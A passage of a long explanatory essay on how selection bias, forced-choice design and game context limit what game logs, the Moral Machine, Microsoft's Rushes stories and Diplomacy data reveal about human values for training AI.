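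GamesBeat asked de Witte whether Medal's data were skewed because players upload only their victories. De Witte called this a shallow criticism, saying that the company has access to all sorts of data, including players' actions. But Medal describes those actions as coming from uploaded clips and controller overlays, so they may be skewed in the same way. De Witte also argued that it is better to start with a very large dataset and work forward than to start with a small one. That may well be right for teaching a model to find its way through a building, but a large number of players helps far less than one might think when estimating what people in general would do.

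### What a large log is worth

Wang and colleagues cite the *Literary Digest* poll of the 1936 US presidential election as a classic warning. Despite receiving more than two million mailed replies, the magazine wrongly predicted that Alf Landon would beat Franklin Roosevelt, who won in a landslide.

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for this kind of error. Let N be the number of people in the population and n the number in the data. For any question with a numerical answer, the average in the data differs from the average in the population by

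error = ρ × √((N − n) / n) × σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the answer, which measures how much people's answers differ. The middle term depends only on the share of the population that the data cover. ρ, which Meng calls the "data defect correlation", is the correlation between taking part and the answer. It is zero if people who would answer yes are as likely to be in the data as people who would answer no.

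The formula can be derived by giving everyone in the population a number R, which is 1 if they are in the data and 0 if they are not. The error equals the covariance of R with the answer, divided by the average of R. The average of R is f = n/N, the covariance is ρ times the standard deviations of R and the answer, and the standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)). Dividing that by f gives √((1 − f)/f), which is the middle term in another form. The derivation doesn't depend on how people came to take part, so the formula holds for a random sample, a mail-in poll or a game log.

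Suppose that Thaw has 2.5 million adult players in a country of 250 million adults. A developer wants to know how many of those adults think it acceptable to rob a sleeper in a game, and the true answer is half. For a yes/no question that divides people evenly, σ is 0.5. Suppose also that ρ is 0.02, so that people who approve of robbery are a little more likely to play. Then

error = 0.02 × √(247.5 / 2.5) × 0.5 ≈ 0.02 × 9.95 × 0.5 ≈ 0.10

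Approval in the log is 60 percent. The usual margin of error for 2.5 million answers is about 0.06 percentage points either way, so the developer would be very confident in a figure that is wrong by 10 points. A random sample of m people has a typical error of σ/√m, which equals the error above when m = n / ((N − n)ρ²), or about 25 people.

Adding players helps slowly. If the correlation stayed at 0.02, the figures would be:

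| Adults who play | Share of all adults | Error | Equally accurate random sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | 1% | 10 points | 25 people |
| 25 million | 10% | 3 points | 278 people |
| 125 million | 50% | 1 point | 2,500 people |

In this example, a correlation as small as 0.02 means that people who approve of robbery are one and a half times as likely to play as people who don't, which is plausible for a game about survival and theft. The Xbox poll suggests that much larger correlations occur. Men made up 93 percent of its sample but only 47 percent of the roughly 129 million people who voted in 2012, so the formula gives a correlation of about 0.05 between being a man and answering the poll. Any attitude or habit on which men and women differ sharply would also be correlated with answering, though less strongly.

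Professional surveys do better, but their effective sample size is still only a small fraction of the number of people who respond. Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between saying one would vote for Donald Trump and taking part in a large academic survey in 2016. With a correlation of that size, answers from 2.3 million people, or 1 percent of eligible voters, would be about as accurate as a random sample of 400.

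*The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (Chooi, 2026) repeated the exercise on 60,000 people interviewed around the 2024 election and found a correlation of −0.0030 among confirmed voters. When Chooi used all respondents to predict Trump's share in each state, every state's sample was only as accurate as a random sample of between 12 and 22 people. The equivalent random sample was 19 people for Texas, which had 4,222 respondents, and 17 for Wyoming, which had 88.

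Two points limit what the formula implies for game logs. First, Meng stresses that data quality depends on the question. A log worth 25 people for a question about the nation is complete for a question about Thaw's players, because n then equals N and the error is zero. Second, the formula concerns averages, whereas a clone learns separate probabilities for each situation. If players who meet a stranger while starving are overrepresented, the clone may still learn correctly what starving players do. It learns incorrectly when people in the same recorded situation differ in ways that affect both whether they appear in the log and what they choose. Even so, *The Data Addition Dilemma* (2024) draws on Meng's result to argue, about training data for machine learning, that more data cannot make up for biased sampling.

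### How an Xbox poll predicted an election

Analysts can often correct a skewed sample, which is the best reply to these objections. The Xbox poll is the main example. Its raw answers pointed to a landslide for Mitt Romney. After adjustment, the estimate for the day before the election was within 0.6 percentage points of Barack Obama's actual share of the two-party vote. The adjusted results were also in line with forecasts from leading forecasters, who had combined hundreds of conventional polls.

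Post-stratification reweights answers so that each group counts in proportion to its share of the population. Suppose 90 percent of Thaw's players are men, and 60 percent of the men but 30 percent of the women approve of robbing sleepers. The raw approval rate is 57 percent. If men and women each make up half the population, the reweighted rate is 45 percent.

Wang and colleagues divided voters much more finely, by sex, race, age, education, state, party, political ideology and vote in the 2008 election. This produced 176,256 combinations, or cells, about one for every two people who answered. Many cells were bound to have few respondents or none, and one respondent is a poor guide to everyone in a cell. The researchers therefore used multilevel regression, which estimates each cell partly from its own answers and partly from patterns in similar cells. The fewer answers a cell has, the more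 its estimate relies on similar cells. The Xbox sample might not include a Black woman over 65 in Montana who had voted for Obama, but the model could use answers from older women, Montanans and former Obama voters elsewhere in the sample.

The second step combined the cells. If p_j is the estimated support for Obama in cell j, and N_j is the number of voters in that cell, the final estimate is

Σ N_j p_j / Σ N_j

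The researchers weighted the Xbox users' opinions in each cell by that cell's relative size in the 2008 exit polls.

The size of the poll did matter here. Women made up only 7 percent of the sample, but 7 percent of 345,858 people is about 24,000. In a poll of 1,000 Xbox users, 70 women would have had to represent more than half of the electorate, and the estimate would have swung with every new respondent. Reweighting corrects imbalances but adds noise, which is less of a problem in a very large sample.

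Which facts the researchers knew about each person also mattered. Age and sex help predict how a person will vote, but their past vote is a much better predictor. Gelman and colleagues found in the Xbox data that demographic weights alone were inadequate, and that adding party, ideology and past vote appeared to remove the remaining bias. This suggests that, among people with the same background and political record, those who answered the Xbox poll were much like those who didn't. Rothschild therefore recommends in *Forecasting with non-representative polls* that such polls be combined with aggressive adjustment for both demographics and partisanship.

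A developer can use the same technique in training. Each line of the log gets a weight w, which is smaller for overrepresented players, and the loss for behavior cloning becomes −Σ w log π_θ(a | s). For the clips, the correct weight is one divided by the probability that a player saves that kind of moment. In the example above, each theft would count 20 times and each exchange 200 times, which restores the true proportions of 200 thefts to 800 exchanges. But the developer can't calculate those probabilities from the clips alone and would need at least some complete recordings.

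### What weighting cannot repair

Thaw's log presents a harder problem than the Xbox poll did. The poll's researchers could ask people about their age, education and politics. Thaw's server records P417's exact food supply but probably not P417's age. Even if it did, robbery has no obvious equivalent of a past vote. A developer would need some earlier record of how people treat strangers, and would need to know how that record is distributed in the whole population. Without both, the developer can adjust the sample to match the public in age and sex, but the adjusted sample may still be just as inclined to steal.

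This is dangerous because Meng's formula also applies within each cell. One cell might be men in their twenties in Ohio who have a college degree. If those who enjoy taking risks are more likely to play Thaw and also more likely to rob, the players in this cell will rob more often than its non-players would. Changing the cell's weight does not change that difference.

Before Chooi analyzed the 2024 survey, its organizers had chosen respondents to match a sample of American adults on traits such as gender and race. Trump voters were still underrepresented, and estimates of Trump's state vote shares had a root-mean-square error of 13 percentage points. Weighting responses to match the actual election result removed most of the error, but pollsters can't do that before an election.

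Chooi partly solved this by using the correlations from 2016 to correct the 2024 figures, which reduced the error to 5 points. This worked because the bias was similar in both years and because election results provide the true figures. There is no national count of people who would rob someone asleep, so a game company can't measure its past bias and correct for it in this way. It would have to ask a small random sample of the public the same question.

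Whether people join an online platform often depends on the trait being studied. Cerina and Duch, in *Artificially Intelligent Opinion Polling*, note that people's political preferences often directly affect which social media platforms they join. A study of vaccination in India in 2021, *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, shows how inaccurate a large platform sample can be. The Global COVID-19 Trends and Impact Survey, which recruited people through Facebook, had a median sample of 25,000, while a survey by the polling firm CVoter had 2,700. Compared with official records, both overestimated the share of adults with a first vaccine dose. The Facebook survey was off by 37 percentage points on average, even after weighting, and the CVoter survey by 14.

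When a group is missing from the data altogether, the multilevel model can fill the empty cell only by assuming that its members resemble people in other cells. This was reasonable for older women in Montana, because older women in other states and other Montanans did answer the poll. But next month's log may contain no players similar to those who quit Thaw after one robbery. The model would then have to infer the quitters' behavior from players who differ from them in being able to tolerate robbery.

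The earlier sessions of players who quit, such as P650, are still on file. Comparing them with the sessions of players who stayed might show whether those who quit used to share more often. That would reveal the direction of the bias and perhaps its rough size, but not what P650 would do in the game as it is now.

### Volunteers, puzzle lovers and paid workers

Similar selection affects other data that enthusiasts produce for AI. In 2023 the OpenAssistant project invited volunteers to write and rate conversations for an open chatbot, with a leaderboard to encourage them. More than 13,500 people contributed over 161,000 messages. Nearly nine in ten of those who answered a survey of contributors were men, and the median age was 26, though answering was also voluntary, so the respondents may not represent all contributors. A small group of enthusiasts did a disproportionate amount of the work,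 so the organizers warned that this group's values and interests were overrepresented. The same concern applies to the people who answered the Moral Machine's dilemmas about self-driving cars or played the stories in *Rushes*.

An unrepresentative group of players can still suit a particular purpose. *DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models on 70 short text games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. The researchers found human players through personal and professional networks, academics and puzzle-solving communities. For each game, at least one person won on their first attempt. The strongest AI model tested on the full set, Claude Opus 5, beat 50 of the 70.

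The human score of 70 is not directly comparable to the best model's 50, although the researchers' chart of model results includes a line marking that humans beat every game. The 70 combines the successes of many people, most likely including some very good puzzle solvers, while the 50 comes from one model that usually had a single try. When the researchers combined the models' successes in a similar way, the total rose to 57. The figures do not show how many games a typical person would beat, and Battleday and colleagues do not claim otherwise. They used the human games only to confirm that people could solve the puzzles, so it made sense to recruit people who love puzzles.

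The same study contains a small example of survivorship bias. On levels that both people and the model Gemini 3.1 Pro beat, people took 49 steps on average and Gemini took 46, a difference that could easily be chance. This comparison leaves out every level that people or Gemini failed to beat, and Gemini beat only 18 of the 70 games.

Paying people changes who takes part but doesn't end self-selection, because paid workers still decide whether to sign up, which tasks to accept and when to stop. They need spare time, and some groups will find the rate too low. Their contributions can also be just as uneven as those of volunteers. In a 2022 project by Anthropic, paid workers tried to provoke a chatbot into harmful answers, and about 50 of the roughly 300 workers produced some 80 percent of the attempts.

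General Intuition now collects data from both recreational players and paid contributors. It uses clips from Medal and also runs Nerve, a platform where people can earn money by playing games, operating robots remotely or giving feedback on the company's models. Medal's clips probably leave out moments that players found too boring to save, which a company can pay someone to record. Nerve probably misses people who would play for fun but not for wages, and its users know that a client is paying for the result.

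Paying players lets a researcher choose whom to approach. Thaw's owner has to accept whoever turns up, and if hardly any players are over 65, weighting the data cannot add more of them. A researcher with a budget can recruit 500 people over 65, ask about their background and invite them to play. The researcher could even offer P650 money to come back for a week. The sample would still be limited to people willing to take part, but it would include some whom the ordinary log loses completely.

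## What a choice in a game reveals about values

If the researcher finds those 500 people over 65 and P650 agrees to come back for a week, the log will cover the right people. The developer will still have to decide what their choices mean.

Two large datasets reveal more about players' values than Thaw's log does. The Moral Machine is a website where players say who should die when a self-driving car crashes. Their answers are what economists call stated preferences, judgments about imaginary cases that have no consequences. *Rushes*, from Microsoft, is a set of interactive stories in which players choose what happens next. Those choices are revealed preferences, because players get the scene they choose, but players never say what they think ought to happen.

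### Thirteen crashes

*The Moral Machine Experiment*, by Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, describes their website as a "serious game". The site opened in June 2016 and gathered 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. In every dilemma, a self-driving car's brakes have failed. The car can stay on course or swerve, and either way it kills one group of one to five characters and spares another. The player sees both outcomes as pictures and clicks on the one they think the car should choose.

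A session has 13 dilemmas, one of which is completely random. The other 12 test six contrasts, with two dilemmas for each: humans or pets, more lives or fewer, young or old, women or men, fit or unfit people, and people of high or low social status. In each of these 12, the program also varies whether the car has to swerve to save a group, whether one group is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. These nine attributes produce about 26 million possible dilemmas, so two players rarely see the same ones.

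To separate the attributes, the researchers used conjoint analysis, a method for estimating how much each feature of an option affects people's choices when many features vary at once. Its main result is the average marginal component effect (AMCE). For age, this is

AMCE = average over s of [P(spared | young, s) − P(spared | old, s)]

Here s is everything else about the group's situation, such as whether it is in the car. Because the program sets these other features at random, young groups are no more likely than old ones to be crossing legally or riding in the car. So any difference in how often players spare young and old groups must come from age.

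The effect for age was 0.49. Because one group dies whenever the other lives in these dilemmas, this means players saved the younger group about 74.5 percent of the time and the older group about 25.5 percent. Players also strongly preferred saving humans over pets and more lives over fewer. Their preference for staying on course was only 0.06, or about 53 percent against 47.

Like the robbery rate in Thaw, an AMCE is an average, so it can hide large differences between players. An effect of about 0.5 could mean that three quarters of players always save the young, or that every player does so three times out of four.

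The size of the effect also depends on which dilemmas the designers included. The age dilemmas always set a younger group against an older one. Awad and colleagues later added a few that set similar groups against each other, but left them out of the main results. They expected that giving these dilemmas equal weight would halve the effects of age, sex, fitness, status and species. The players' opinions would be the same, but the average for age would combine an effect of 0.49 with an effect of zero, because age can't affect the choice when both groups are the same age.

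### Checking the players

Players who finished a session could fill in a survey, and Awad and colleagues analyzed answers from 492,921 of them. Most were men, most had been to college, and most were in their twenties or thirties. The researchers acknowledge that the sample is self-selected and warn policymakers not to treat the results as definitive.

The results largely held up under several checks. The effects were similar for the first and thirteenth dilemmas of a session, and for options on the left and right of the screen. Their direction and order were the same on phones and computers, and among people who took the survey. Post-stratifying the American players by sex, age, income and education changed the direction or order of only one effect, the weak preference for pedestrians over passengers. Players in countries culturally closer to the United States also tended to answer more like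 Americans (a correlation of 0.49), which would be hard to explain if people were clicking carelessly.

This is good evidence that the answers are stable. But every check used answers to the same kind of question, in which the player had to choose which of two groups to sacrifice. A player who thought the car should ignore age and sex had no option to say so.

### The missing option

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, asked people in the United States and Britain how self-driving cars should be programmed, with a separate question for each attribute except species. A random half had to choose, for example, between killing men to save women and killing women to save men. The other half had a third option, to treat the lives of men and women equally.

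When forced to choose, 87.7 percent of participants saved women, while 97.9 percent of those in a separate group that could choose equality did so. Participants were assigned to the groups at random, so the two groups should have had similar opinions. If so, at least 85.6 percent of people would save women when forced to choose but prefer equality when it is an option.

A choice between two options shows only which of the two a person ranks higher. If a game offers only saving women or saving men, a player who ranks equal treatment first, saving women second and saving men third will make the same choice as a player who ranks saving women first, saving men second and equal treatment last, so the two players can't be distinguished no matter how many times they face this choice.

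A forced choice also reveals little about how strongly people feel. The Moral Machine's own analysis found only a weak preference for saving women, which is consistent with the 87.7 percent figure. When the options differ only in sex, a slight leaning is enough to decide the choice, and even people with no leaning have to click something. In the Moral Machine's dilemmas, other attributes vary too and can outweigh a slight leaning.

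Bigman and Gray worried that people might like the third option merely because it didn't mention killing. In a second study, with 843 Americans, they replaced it with a car that decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still wanted the car to ignore sex (92.6 percent), fitness (88.8 percent) and status (84.7 percent), but 53.1 percent preferred to spare people who were crossing legally. In a third study, 89.9 percent of 993 people preferred a car that considers only features of the situation, such as the number of lives at stake, to one that also considers who the people are.

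In one thought experiment, the Moral Machine is changed to make people choose between Black and white pedestrians. The totals might well show a racial bias, but nobody would conclude that the public wants racist cars.

### Wording and sliders

In *Reply to Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues accept that the way researchers measure preferences affects the answers, but argue that this also applies to their critics' work. "Treat equally" sounds pleasant, but the same policy could be described as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately. When the second study used less flattering wording, support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions.

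They also argue that a player who wanted cars to ignore age could have decided every dilemma on other grounds. If millions had done this, the effect of age would have disappeared. That's true, but it is hard to do when looking at a picture of a child, and the player may never have thought of the answers as a vote on policy. A person can believe that cars should not consider age and still save the child when a particular crash leaves only two options.

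The most useful part of the reply is its unpublished data. After their 13 dilemmas, players could open a page with nine sliders, one for each attribute, and set how much each should matter. The midpoint meant treating both sides equally. More than 99 percent of the players who saw this page moved at least one slider, giving the researchers answers from 585,531 people.

On the sliders, players again showed a strong preference for saving humans, more lives, the young and people crossing legally. They most often chose equal treatment for the four attributes on which their preferences in the dilemmas had been weak: sex, fitness, staying on course, and pedestrians over passengers. The two methods clearly differed only on social status. Players had favored people of high status in the dilemmas, but on the sliders they most often treated high and low status alike. Awad and colleagues suggest that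 the dilemmas had revealed a bias that players would not want a car to act on.

The sliders are weaker evidence than the number of players suggests, because they didn't start in the middle. Each began at a rough estimate of the player's preference, based on the dilemmas they had just answered. A player who had mostly saved the young found the age slider already set toward the young and had to drag it back to express a belief in equality. This may have made the sliders agree with the dilemmas more than they otherwise would. The result for status is more convincing, because players moved that slider to equality from a starting point that favored high status.

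The two sides disagree less than their exchange suggests. In both studies, equality was the most common answer for sex, fitness and status when people could choose it. The results mainly conflict over age: about 80 percent of Bigman and Gray's participants chose equal treatment, but the slider responses clearly favored the young. Neither study can settle this, because Bigman and Gray's used flattering words and the slider had a biased starting point. A fairer test would start the slider in the middle and use participants who had not just answered 13 forced choices.

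### From clicks to a rule for cars

It is reasonable to force players to choose, because a car's software also has to choose something. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) treats the Moral Machine's players as voters on that choice. It uses 18,254,285 comparisons by 1,303,778 people to build a system that can decide any dilemma of this type.

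They describe each outcome with a list of 23 numbers, x, which includes the number of characters of each type and whether they are crossing legally. Voter i has a list of weights, βᵢ, and the score of an outcome is the sum of its features multiplied by the voter's weights, written βᵢ·x. The probability that this voter prefers outcome x to outcome z is

Φ(βᵢ·(x − z))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a difference in scores into a probability, much as σ does in a reward model. The researchers fit a set of weights for each voter, average the weights over all voters, and have the car choose the outcome with the highest average score.

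They also prove that, with this averaged model, the choice of voting rule hardly matters. The option with the highest average score is among the winners under any rule that treats all voters alike and all options alike, and never penalizes an option for gaining support. But the system still isn't neutral between ways of settling disagreements, because averaging settles them before the voting rule applies.

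To test the shortcut, Noothigattu and colleagues compared its decisions with those they got by sampling from the individual models and applying a standard voting rule. The two agreed in 98.2 percent of cases with two options and 95.1 percent of cases with ten. The averaged model therefore summarizes the individual models well, but the test can't show whether those models describe the voters well.

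There are reasons to doubt that the individual models are accurate. Each voter made about 14 comparisons, or roughly one session, and each model has 23 weights. With more weights than comparisons, a model can usually fit all of a voter's answers and still mispredict the next one. In the researchers' simulations, which used only ten features, 30 comparisons per voter led to the right group decision 84 percent of the time, and 100 comparisons raised this to 92 percent. The researchers expect much of the error to cancel out across voters. That may be true of the average, but errors in individual models could still misrepresent who disagrees with whom, and these models are the only record of that.

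The system also gives weight to any feature on its list. Noothigattu and colleagues ask whether sex and profession should help decide who dies. The dilemmas varied the characters' status, and players favored those with higher status. A car trained on their clicks would therefore probably favor an executive over a homeless person, whereas one that followed the most common slider setting would treat them equally.

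### What averaging does to a minority

Even if each person's values are modelled perfectly, averaging the models can underrepresent minorities. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) studies averaging in a population of two groups, each with uniform views. It finds that the minority wins a smaller share of the disputed cases than its share of the population, even when everyone answers honestly. The shortfall grows as the groups' views diverge.

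A simple case shows why. Take dilemmas with just two features and draw each group's weights as an arrow. The arrows are equally long and separated by an angle φ, which is larger the more the groups disagree. The averaged weights form a third arrow between them, closer to the majority's. If the minority makes up a share α of the population and the dilemmas are spread evenly in all directions, the minority wins a fraction ψ/φ of the disputes, where

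tan ψ = α sin φ / (1 − α + α cos φ)

A minority of 30 percent wins about 26 percent of disputes when the arrows are at right angles, but only about 13 percent when the angle is 150 degrees. So a minority has less influence on the majority's rule when it has more reason to object to it.

The average also depends on where the website became popular. The 130 countries that Awad and colleagues compared had between 101 and 448,125 respondents each. If every player counts equally, the country with the most respondents has more than 4,000 times the weight of the one with the fewest. This affects the average because the preference for saving the young was much weaker in a cluster of countries that includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia than in a cluster made up largely of Latin American countries.

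### Players who kept coming back

Researchers still use these data to compare methods of aligning AI. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) studied ways of training one model for many people who disagree. They tested these methods on four sets of human choices: the Moral Machine, kidney allocation, food donations, and chatbot answers.

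One method the researchers consider is to pick a person at random for each decision and do what that person would want. Under this rule, a 30 percent minority would win 30 percent of disputes on average, and nobody could gain by exaggerating. However, the rule fell short of the maximum total estimated benefit by 41.8 percent on the Moral Machine data, but by only 15.7 percent on the kidney data. They found that people in the kidney data mostly disagreed about how much a feature should matter, while the Moral Machine's players often disagreed about which side it should favor.

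To estimate individual preferences, they kept only players with between 100 and 500 responses and screened out bots. This avoids fitting a long list of weights to 14 answers, but it also limits the study to people who played much more than usual. Players in the sample used to check the models had made 69 comparisons on average, or more than five sessions, while the typical player completed about one session. (Since 69 is less than the minimum of 100, a "response" probably means one side of a dilemma, which would put the real minimum at about 50 dilemmas, or four sessions.)

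A player who returns for a fourth session probably enjoys the dilemmas, wants to work out a consistent position, or is curious how the site will respond to different answers. After each session, the site shows players which character they saved most, which they sacrificed most, and how they compare with others. By the fourth session, a player has seen this summary three times and may be playing to change it. Awad and colleagues recognized this possibility and found that results from first sessions alone had the same direction and order as those from the full data. But they checked this for players in general, so we can't tell from it whether the most persistent players differ from the rest.

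Even with this much data, the individual models predicted poorly. On choices not used to train them, they were right 60.1 percent of the time, when guessing would be right half the time. Their average log loss, the penalty used earlier for behavior cloning, was 1.005. Lower is better, and a model that gave every option a probability of 50 percent would have scored 0.69, so the models were often confident and wrong. On the food donations, similar models were right 79.5 percent of the time with only 45 comparisons per person. Those choices had fewer features, and the people making them were stakeholders in the program.

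Part of the difficulty may be that the Moral Machine's players did not have settled views on 20 kinds of character. Wojtowicz and colleagues also estimated how much including each player in the data would help or harm every other player. When they made these estimates separately from two random halves of each player's answers, the two sets had a correlation of only 0.08. A developer could learn very little from such estimates about which players an averaged rule would harm.

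### Choosing the next scene

*Rushes* avoids some of these problems, since players experience the results of their choices and don't have to imagine being a car. Microsoft researchers recruited 8,167 unpaid participants through Xbox Insiders, a program whose members volunteer to test unreleased games and features. Xu and colleagues recorded 44,226 choices in six stories written by the language model GPT-4o, with images, video and narration. Players usually had four options at each turning point, and the story continued from the one they picked.

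The researchers then tested how well different methods could predict a player's choices. They used the first 80 percent of each player's choices for training and the last 20 percent for testing, with these results:

| Method | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Matrix factorization (SVD) | 37.7% |
| Most popular option | 36.4% |
| GPT-5, given the player's earlier choices | 34.2% |
| GPT-5, without them | 30.9% |
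| Random guess | 25.4% |

Matrix factorization, the technique behind many recommendation systems, describes each player and each option with a short list of numbers and predicts the option that best matches the player. It correctly predicted about 110 more of the 8,293 test choices than popularity did, and this small lead is the main evidence that the choices contain information about individual taste. The lead disappears among people who played two or more games, for whom popularity was right 37.8 percent of the time and matrix factorization 36.8 percent. Xu and colleagues suggest that keen players may be exploring, which would mean deliberately choosing something unlike their earlier choices.

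The paper interprets GPT-5's result as an "engagement gap", in which language models fail to capture what particular people enjoy. However, the comparison gives the simpler methods an advantage. The popularity method uses earlier players' choices, while GPT-5 had only the story and one player's history. Newer models may do better, and a fairer test would also give them the earlier players' choices.

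More important for alignment, predictions were less accurate when a player moved to another story. Matrix factorization was right 38.9 percent of the time when it had data on the player's earlier choices in the same game, but only 29.1 percent when it had data on the player only from other games. Xu and colleagues conclude that preferences depend heavily on context, so someone who likes action in science fiction may not want it in a mystery.

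The drop probably exaggerates this a little, because a player with no history in a game is likely to be near its beginning, where choices are harder to predict for everyone. The popularity method was right 30.5 percent of the time at the first choice and 42.1 percent at the fifth. Still, the data show little sign that players' tastes carry over from one story to the next, though the same model wrote all six stories and the players all came from the same program. It would be rash to expect these choices to predict what the players want outside stories.

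Xu and colleagues describe the players as English speakers who are used to games, and warn against generalizing without further evidence to people who don't play games or don't speak English.

### Is a wish about a story a value?

In a *Rushes*-style story, the crew of a spaceship might discover a stowaway. The player can hide her, question her, report her to the captain or lock her in the airlock. A player who picks the airlock may think their character would do it, may want to see how the captain reacts, or may have hidden her last time and want to try something else. None of these reasons involves believing that anyone should lock a stowaway in an airlock.

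The choice does reveal something of value. If an AI system's job is to tell this player a story, it should learn which scenes the player enjoys, and a system that gives everyone the majority's favorite will disappoint many people. Enjoyment is good, and people differ in what they enjoy. In this limited sense, *Rushes* is a dataset about values, and arguably a better one than a survey would be. Xu and colleagues cite research on creative writing that found people's stated tastes often fail to predict their choices.

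If a developer uses the same choices to train an assistant that gives advice or acts on someone's behalf, the developer is treating what a person wants to see next as what the person thinks should happen. These can differ outside fiction too, as when someone watches another episode at two in the morning despite thinking they should sleep. Xu and colleagues recognize the danger, warning that methods for increasing engagement can also serve addictive design and condemning the use of the data for manipulation. That warning makes sense only if people can repeatedly choose things that are neither good for them nor what they would endorse.

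The Moral Machine has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Its players say what the car should do, so their answers are at least meant as moral judgments. But they give up nothing by answering, and may have thought about the question for only a few seconds. Combining the two designs would not necessarily give a developer both advantages. If players of *Rushes* had to say what the crew *should* do and then saw the result, they would have a reason to name the scene they wanted to watch rather than what they thought was right.

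### Who writes the options

The *Rushes* data include the rejected options, but players could choose only from what GPT-4o had written. GPT-4o was prompted to write options that were "fully ACTIONABLE (not vague or mental)" and visually engaging. After the opening scene, it was also prompted to write tense, cinematic events with plenty of action. Another step removed options too similar to earlier ones.

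These instructions make sense for an entertaining game, but they also mean that a player who wanted the crew to wait a day and think would rarely have seen that option listed. If a developer found that *Rushes* players nearly always choose bold action over patience, that might reflect the prompt more than the players' values. Players could also suggest their own options, and those suggestions could show what the menus lacked, but the benchmark tests only whether a model can predict which listed option a player picked.

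An option's popularity has the same limitation. Each scene in *Rushes* has four options, but players' choices are as concentrated as if they were spread evenly over about 2.8. Some of this concentration would occur even if players chose at random, because a scene that only one player reaches has only one recorded choice. The rest could reflect shared tastes, or GPT-4o may tend to write one or two weak options per scene. Separating these explanations would require a different set of options for the same scene.

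Thaw's developer is in a good position to try this. A player who finds a sleeper can take food or walk away, and 60 percent take food. The developer could give a random half of these players a third button that wakes the sleeper and offers a trade. If only 25 percent of that half took food, while the other half continued as before, it would mean that more than half of the thefts happened only because players had no way to offer a trade. The developer could not learn this from the existing log, however many encounters it contained.

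The new figure would also depend on which options the game offered. Some of the remaining robbers might have preferred to leave a note and repay the food later. The wording would matter too, as it did for Bigman and Gray. More players would probably choose a button marked "offer a trade" than one marked "wake a stranger who may be armed".

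## Conduct that a game permits and ordinary life does not

Thaw's rules let players steal, however the developer words the buttons. A poker player may bluff and a boxer may punch an opponent because the other person has agreed to something they would object to elsewhere. P417 may also have been playing a role, as an actor plays a murderer. The stakes were small too, since P650 lost some imaginary food and an evening's progress, whereas someone robbed on a real frozen island might die. A developer can use the theft at 20:58:40 to learn how P417 treats people only if someone first shows that this kind of behavior carries over from the game to ordinary life.

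### The magic circle

The best-known name for the boundary around play, the "magic circle", comes from the Dutch historian Johan Huizinga. In *Homo Ludens* (1938), he listed it with the card table, the stage and the tennis court among the places people set apart for an activity with its own rules. According to Stenros's *In Defence of a Magic Circle*, the phrase appears only six times in the English translation. The game designers Katie Salen and Eric Zimmerman made it a central concept in their 2004 textbook *Rules of Play*. In their version, players enter the circle voluntarily, and actions inside it take on meanings they don't have outside.

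Critics object that the idea of a "magic circle" separates games too sharply from the rest of life. Thomas Malaby, who studied backgammon gamblers in Greece, noted that games can affect players' money, status and relationships. Daniel Pargman and Peter Jakobsson visited keen players at home and found little separation between play and ordinary life, since people often played while watching television or waiting for pasta to cook. Zimmerman rejects the rigid boundary that critics attribute to him, and Stenros found it hard to name any scholar who had insisted on one.

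Stenros's own proposal is more useful for interpreting a log. He separates a player's playful state of mind, the agreement among players about what they are doing, and the places and objects that a culture recognizes as meant for play. These usually occur together but can occur separately. P417 and P650 were certainly in the same game. P417 may have thought of the robbery as fun among people who had signed up for it, while P650, who quit 15 minutes later, may never have accepted that other players could rob a sleeper. The server would record the same theft whether or not the two players agreed about this.

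### What it means for behavior to map

In *The Mapping Principle, and a Research Framework for Virtual Worlds* (2010), the communication researcher Dmitri Williams turned the argument about boundaries into a testable question about how far behavior in a virtual world corresponds to, or "maps" onto, behavior in the real one. If the two correspond, researchers can use virtual worlds to study things they could never arrange outside them; otherwise, their findings apply only to the game. Williams argued that researchers should check for this correspondence rather than assume it.

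Behavior in a game can help predict which players are honest in ordinary life, yet be a poor measure of how often people steal there. Suppose that 60 of 100 Thaw players rob sleepers, and that each of the 100 later finds a lost wallet. Six of the 60 robbers keep the wallet, and so do two of the other 40. Robbers are then twice as likely as the others to keep it (10 percent against 5), so the game log contains information about who is honest. But 60 percent of players steal in the game and only 8 percent keep the wallet, and a model trained on the log by behavior cloning would learn the 60 percent rate.

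### Lies marked by the people who told them

Diplomacy is useful for studying conduct that a game permits because its players make written promises that the rules don't require them to keep. But messages and moves are not enough to identify a lie. If the person playing Germany promises to support England and then doesn't, they may have lied, changed their mind or entered the wrong order.

In *It Takes Two to Lie*, Peskov, Cheng and colleagues (2020) got around this by having senders mark each message as truthful or a lie and recipients mark whether they believed it. The data covers 12 games and 17,289 messages. Senders marked only about 5 percent as lies, fewer than the game's reputation might suggest.

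In one of these games, Russia opened by proposing an alliance to Turkey, and soon afterwards agreed to keep the Black Sea free of troops. Russia's player marked both messages as lies, and Turkey believed both. Four game years later, when Turkey had no supply centers left, Russia's player apologized for the betrayal, explained that Turkey was usually their favorite country, and added, "It's cool we got to do this study huh?"

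This exchange supports the idea of a magic circle. Each time Russia's player lied to Turkey, the player told the researchers the truth about it. The player had nothing to lose by being honest with them, so this doesn't prove much about the player's character, but it shows that someone can deceive an opponent while being open with people outside the game. A developer who had only the messages to Turkey would miss the player's honesty with the researchers.

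### Training Cicero on conversations that contain lies

Several of the researchers behind Diplodocus, the agent that plays Diplomacy without talking, also built Cicero, which negotiates. For *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models*, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022) obtained 125,261 games from the website webDiplomacy, of which 40,408 included conversation, with nearly 13 million messages in all.

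An agent that only imitated these players would be easy to fool. Meta AI's announcement, *CICERO* (2022), gives the example of an opponent who writes that they are glad the agent has agreed to move out of Paris. In the log, players write this only after a real agreement, so an imitator might leave Paris even though it never agreed to.

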